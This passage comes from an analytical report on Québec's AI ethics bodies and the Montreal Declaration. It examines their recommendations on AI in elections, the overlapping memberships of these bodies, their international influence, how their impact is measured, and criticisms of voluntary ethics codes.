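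Parties would have to keep a digital register of all their political communications, showing the tools they used and the audience they targeted. They would also have to follow the same privacy rules as other private organisations. Outside elections, the government would restrict or ban software capable of mass surveillance, and create a unit to run public consultations properly.

Some recommendations overlap with earlier proposals or existing work. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy had already urged the government in 2024 to strengthen Élections Québec's ability to study AI's effects on elections, and the ninth recommendation is for Élections Québec to build up much the same capacity. The last two are for the FRQ to strengthen networks that share knowledge about AI and democracy, and to develop tools for assessing AI systems ethically. Obvia is already such a network and has made such a tool, though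 not one specifically for political information.

The clearest overlap is in recommendation 12. Légaré and Boucher want Élections Québec and the Assembly's ethics commissioner to guide the drafting of a voluntary code in which the parties jointly give up harmful uses of AI. They suggest that parties also promise not to buy online engagement to fake public support, and discourage their supporters from using practices the code rules out. The avis lists an existing code by IVADO and CEIMIA beside the recommendation, as another organisation's proposal, so the CEST knew about it.

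The main difference is which bodies would back the code. IVADO and CEIMIA have expertise, but no official role in running elections or overseeing politicians' conduct. A code that the electoral and ethics authorities had helped to write would probably be harder for a party to dismiss, though it would still be voluntary. Under the next recommendation, which goes further, Élections Québec would study deceptive practices and consider whether to regulate them on the model of consumer protection law.

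Parties already had a code to sign, so Recommendation 12 meets an unmet need only if that need was for official backing. The Assembly's motion had already supplied some of that backing by the time the avis came out. The rest of the avis fits the CEST's rule much better, because nobody outside government can give an electoral officer new powers or rewrite a party's privacy obligations.

### The same people in different bodies

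Many of the same names appear in the credits of the Conseil's reflection, the elections code and the avis, which helps explain the overlap. In another example, IVADO staff contributed to *L’intelligence artificielle au service des municipalités* (Kohn, Jieutsa and Linder, 2026), a guide for towns and cities.

| Person | Roles |
|---|---|
| Marc-Antoine Dilhac | Headed the committee that drew up the Declaration; co-wrote the elections code; has ties to Obvia and IVADO |
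| Catherine Régis | Co-led the Conseil's group on Québec's international role; co-wrote the elections code; contributed to the municipal guide; has ties to IVADO and Mila |
| Lyse Langlois | Director of Obvia since 2018; co-led the Conseil's group on societal effects; member of a cybersecurity expert group that the MCN set up in 2022 |
| Jocelyn Maclure | President of the CEST until 2024; part of the Declaration's drafting team; co-led the same Conseil group as Langlois |
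| Guillaume Chicoisne | Adviser at IVADO and member of the CEST; helped write the Declaration; chaired half the meetings of the expert committee for the elections avis |
| Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin | Member of the CEST; head of CIRANO, a Montréal research centre; co-led the Conseil's group on work |
| Réjean Roy | Co-wrote the Conseil's final report; contributed to the municipal guide for IVADO |

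In a 2020 study of Québec's AI network, Maxime Colleret and Yves Gingras criticised the community as too closely knit. Close ties can make agreement between these bodies look like stronger evidence than it is, because some of the same people may have supported an idea at Obvia, IVADO and the CEST.

Another worry is that the people advising on AI investment had an interest in the outcome. The co-leaders of the Conseil's group on investment came from the FRQ, which funds research, IVADO, which receives research funding, and Scale AI, which promotes AI in industry. The final report recommended that the government invest significantly more in AI research. That recommendation may well be right, and it put particular emphasis on the social sciences and humanities.

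The usual reply is that Québec has few people who know both AI and ethics or law, that most of them work at a few universities, and that excluding anyone with a second affiliation would leave public bodies with less competent advice. The CEST also requires its outside experts to declare their interests. The Conseil's co-leaders included people from a trade union federation, the order of engineers and a regional health authority.

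In his opening remarks at Obvia's 2024 event, Pierrich Plusquellec, one of Obvia's scientific directors, argued that Obvia, Mila, IVADO and others should avoid needless divisions and present themselves to the world as a single hub. This makes sense for attracting partners and helping companies, but less so for the CEST, whose advice is valuable to a minister partly because it may differ from what the research institutes want.

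Scarce expertise justifies sharing people, but outsiders still need to check their conclusions. Some evidence suggests that shared membership has not stopped these bodies from criticising each other. Chicoisne's employer had helped produce the elections code, but the avis whose expert committee he had helped chair still recommended that public authorities guide the drafting of such a code. The Conseil's report, with co-leaders from most of these organisations, called for a binding law and an independent regulator, which could have constrained some of their own work.

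## How far has Québec shaped AI ethics norms?

Québec's work on AI ethics is fairly well known abroad, but there is little evidence that it has changed binding rules. Researchers who compare AI principles often include the Montreal Declaration. UNESCO has held public deliberations like those the Declaration's team ran, and people from Montréal work in several international AI bodies.

Québec's influence on AI ethics norms could take several forms, and each needs its own evidence. A researcher can cite a text without agreeing with it, a UN agency can borrow a way of running workshops without adopting the principles that came out of them, and an expert from Montréal can sit on an international committee without changing its decisions.

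### Citations of the Declaration

The Declaration entered the academic literature early. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, compared it with five other sets of principles, including one from a conference at Asilomar, California, and one from a British House of Lords committee. They chose recent texts on AI's effects on society as a whole, all from reputable organisations. The six texts contained 47 principles, seven of them from the Declaration.

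Floridi and Cowls sorted the 47 principles under five headings: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. Explicability means that people can understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it. By their count, the Declaration covered all five.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 AI ethics documents, including 20 from the United States, 14 from the United Kingdom and one from Canada, the Montreal Declaration. No principle appeared in all 84. Transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half, but the documents differed on what these principles meant, why they mattered and how to apply them.

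Both studies seem to have used the Declaration's preliminary version. Floridi and Cowls took the text that was public on 1 May 2018, and Jobin and colleagues date theirs to November 2017. The final version added principles on solidarity and sustainable development. These were unusual at the time, and Jobin and colleagues found solidarity in only six of their 84 documents and sustainability in 14. Floridi and Cowls write that only one of their six texts, a European one, defends solidarity, but the final Declaration also did by the time their article came out in September 2019. Both comparisons therefore missed much of what the public consultation had contributed.

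Later surveys include the Declaration. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) lists its ten final principles, though it gives the date as 2017, and *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025) summarises its three aims in a short paragraph. Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) also includes it in the bibliography. These mentions are good evidence that specialists know the text.

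Similarities between the Montreal Declaration and other AI ethics texts are not evidence that other organisations took their principles from it. Two sets of principles can look alike because one team copied the other or because both borrowed from a third source. Four of Floridi and Cowls's five headings are the standard principles of bioethics, which are decades older than any of these texts. A committee in Montréal and one in Brussels could both arrive at autonomy and justice without reading each other's work. A draft, a record of a meeting or distinctive shared wording would be better evidence of copying.

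Floridi and Cowls trace how their framework influenced later AI ethics guidelines. AI4People, a European forum, used the framework to make 20 recommendations to the European Commission. The Commission's expert group then largely adopted the framework in its ethics guidelines, which in turn influenced the OECD's recommendation on AI. The Declaration was one of the six texts Floridi and Cowls analysed, so it may have had a small part in this. But any such influence passed through European bodies, and Floridi and Cowls were describing work they had taken part in. Floridi chaired AI4People and belonged to the Commission's expert group, and Cowls was AI4People's rapporteur.

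### UNESCO and the Global Partnership on AI

The best example of a Québec method being used elsewhere is UNESCO's Open Dialogue on AI, an international consultation that began in 2020. The Montréal Declaration website lists it as a linked initiative. Dilhac's research group, Algora Lab, helped to run it with Mila. It had about 50 deliberative activities, compared with about 15 workshops for the Declaration. Algora Lab and Obvia have also written a guide for people taking part in public deliberations on AI.

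UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. The Open Dialogue was only one of its sources, as UNESCO had also appointed a group of experts to write the draft, which governments then negotiated. So the Declaration's team helped spread its way of consulting people, but that doesn't show how much the participants or the Declaration changed the recommendation.

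CEIMIA has given Québec a more permanent place in international work on AI. Canada and France led the launch of the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, and CEIMIA supported its expert groups on responsible AI and data governance. Institutes in France and Japan support other parts of the partnership's work. The partnership joined forces with the OECD on 1 July 2024 and now has 44 members and more than 500 experts, according to CEIMIA's *Rapport d’activités*.

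This change probably moved CEIMIA further from writing norms. The OECD now coordinates the policy projects that members agree on, while CEIMIA and its French and Japanese counterparts run more exploratory, applied ones. One of CEIMIA's projects is Weave, an open database with more than two billion rows of electricity data from British smart meters. Weave is useful for research on cutting emissions but has little to do with ethical norms. CEIMIA's guidelines on algorithmic transparency in the public sector are more relevant, as is its work with Mila on gender equality and diversity in AI, which produced a policy guide for governments.

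CEIMIA counts 87 project outputs since 2021 and says more than 60 organisations have tested or adopted them. Testing a tool is much easier than adopting it, so a single figure for both is hard to interpret. The Global Partnership started from the OECD's AI principles, so CEIMIA has mostly helped to apply norms that others wrote.

The CEST has a smaller international role. In 2024-25, at the economy ministry's request, it contributed to reporting on how governments are implementing UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation. That recommendation already existed, so the CEST had more chance to shape UNESCO's text on the ethics of neurotechnology, which it commented on as a preliminary draft. It also helped review a UNESCO framework of AI skills for students, published in French in February 2025.

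Yoshua Bengio personally has much more influence than any of these bodies, but not all of it should be credited to Québec. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, published in 2025 and 2026. The British government commissioned the report after hosting an international AI safety summit in November 2023. Neither the CEST nor the Québec government gave Bengio this role.

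Québec deserves some indirect credit, because public money helped build the research community around Bengio in Montréal. But he would still have chaired the safety report if he had moved to Toronto, and the CEST, Obvia and CEIMIA would have kept the same mandates.

### The CEST's influence inside Québec

The CEST's best documented effect is on the province's own colleges and universities. In May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out, the commission began work on generative AI in higher education with the Conseil supérieur de l'éducation, which advises the province on education. They formed a committee of experts and consulted universities, colleges and other organisations in the sector. Their avis came out in April 2024 with 20 recommendations, mainly for the higher education ministry. They advised the government not to rush and to start from what people in higher education needed.

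In August 2024, the ministry announced a national consultation body on AI, whose tasks include developing a common vision and guiding principles for the use of AI in colleges and universities. The CEST describes this as an explicit and favourable response to one of the avis's main recommendations. On 8 October, the presidents of the CEST and the education council presented the avis at the body's first meeting.

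This claim of influence is more convincing than most, because the recommendation was specific, the ministry acted within four months and the new body invited the two presidents to speak. But the account is the CEST's own, and the education council shares the credit. The ministry might also have set up a similar body anyway, since universities everywhere were deciding how to handle chatbots. The CEST adds that institutions have used the recommendations in guides, teaching materials and policies.

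The CEST also used the 8 October meeting to calculate that its interventions are 85% useful to public decision-makers, against a target of 75%. More than 30 people attended, and 17 answered a survey. Their marks out of ten for the documents, the content, the explanations and answers, the relevance to their daily work and the length of the presentation averaged 8.5.

The 85% is a score for one presentation, based on responses from about half the audience, whose committee existed partly because of the avis. Only the relevance mark directly measures usefulness, and the survey could not show whether anyone later used the advice. The score is reasonable feedback on a talk but weak evidence about a year of public advice.

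The CEST also counted 26 interventions aimed at decision-makers and 27 aimed at the public in 2024-25, against a target of 12 for each. An intervention can be an avis that took more than a year to write, a letter, a meeting or a place on a committee, so the total mostly measures how active the CEST is. The CEST doesn't inflate every item, though, as it counts all 17 of the year's bulletins as one intervention.

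The economy ministry also evaluated the CEST favourably. It supported continued funding and found the commission's work useful and its mission unique. The ministry sent questionnaires to people who had used the CEST's work and to experts who had contributed to it, read clients' testimonials and checked whether the CEST had met its targets. Most of the people consulted were likely to think well of the commission. The CEST also advises the ministry, which concluded, among other things, that the commission's work was consistent with the government's priorities. That is an odd reason to praise an independent adviser. However, the ministry also had a financial reason to be critical, since an unfavourable finding could have saved it money.

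The Gouvernement du Québec's *Indice de performance de l'administration publique Bulletin 2024-2025* gives the CEST 89% overall, against an average of 83%. The index includes the quality of the commission's strategic plan and the share of planned results it achieved. The index does not measure the share of the commission's recommendations that ministries carried out, which would be the most direct test of its influence.

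### Binding rules

In March 2026, more than seven years after the Declaration, Québec still had no law specifically on AI, according to the CEST's elections avis. Even within the province, then, no AI law had turned the Declaration's principles into rights, which is one possible test of Québec's influence.

The privacy reform that the National Assembly passed in 2021, known as Law 25, is the most relevant of the general laws that apply to AI. An organisation that makes a decision about someone entirely by automated means must tell the person. If the person asks, it must also give the reasons and the main factors and parameters behind the decision.

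The Montréal Declaration similarly calls for people to know when an AI system has made a decision affecting them, and for the justification to reveal "the most important factors and parameters". The wording is close enough to suggest a connection, but the European Union's data protection law, which applied from May 2018, before the final Declaration, already had rules on automated decisions. Québec's legislators could have used either text, both or neither.

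The Declaration's website also links the Declaration to a November 2021 report on the responsible use of AI in finance by the Autorité des marchés financiers, the province's financial regulator. Financial firms have good reason to read the regulator's recommendations carefully, but the recommendations are not binding.

The international texts that the Declaration might have influenced are also mostly soft law. The UNESCO and OECD recommendations carry political weight, and governments can base laws on them, but neither is a treaty.

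### Criticisms of voluntary ethics

Diane Poitras, as head of Québec's privacy regulator, argued before federal parliamentarians that it was time to move from voluntary principles to binding rules, and even to ban some systems that go against democratic values. She acknowledged that AI has many advantages, and she called the Declaration "a kind of voluntary code" and a step in the right direction (transcript on openparliament.ca). She thought it normal to start with voluntary principles because finding the right balance and passing legislation takes a long time.

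Poitras's testimony includes the best defence of the Declaration, which is that voluntary principles can prepare the way for a law. This defence weakens the longer the law takes to arrive, and Québec's AI bodies are still producing voluntary texts, such as the elections code by CEIMIA and IVADO.

*Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité* (Bretel, 2023) offers some evidence on what signing the Declaration means in practice. Bretel contacted nearly 150 signatory organisations and carried out about ten interviews. The participants included investment funds, software companies, artists and human rights institutes. Some had signed after reflecting on ethics in general, and others after bad experiences such as harassment, plagiarism or identity theft. Many signatories had only a distant connection with computing and treated the Declaration as a general code of ethics.

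Bretel asked mainly about the principle of responsibility. A few answers were specific. One organisation had an ethicist take responsibility for a project from design to launch, and another wanted models that outsiders could audit. But participants often used "responsibility" as a synonym for ethics, and Bretel concluded that organisations were still working out which ethical and legal problems applied to them. The few who agreed to talk were probably more committed than the rest. Dilhac was also one of Bretel's supervisors, so this was not an independent evaluation. Any bias would probably have favoured the Declaration, which makes the modest findings more believable.

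Another criticism is that talk of ethics helped to promote the AI industry. In a 2020 article, *How to translate artificial intelligence?*, the sociologists Jonathan Roberge, Marius Senneville and Kevin Morin used the Declaration as an example of stakeholders setting the terms of the debate while avoiding substantive commitments. Jobin and colleagues mention a similar worry that companies may use AI guidelines in general to avoid regulation. One of Bretel's participants, speaking as an insider, said that new technologies stay in the hands of ethicists for longer and longer because this is cheaper and more flexible for organisations than law.

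CEIMIA's strategic objectives openly include raising the profile of Québec's and Canada's AI sectors in responsible AI. A region can promote itself this way and still deserve its good reputation. The participant who complained about cost also thought that ethics should come first, because the law is strong but slow.

The Declaration also makes demands that an industry lobby would not have made. It calls on companies to open their code to public authorities for checking, test systems strictly before selling them, and treat users' digital activity as labour that creates value. It does favour developers on one point, stating that when a reliable system causes harm while being used as intended, it is unreasonable to blame the people who developed or used it. But most of its demands would be expensive for companies if enforced.

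The criticism is stronger when it concerns how organisations use the Declaration. A company can sign it, gain a better reputation and postpone the expensive parts indefinitely. Antoine Congost's account of the signatories in 2024 is similar.
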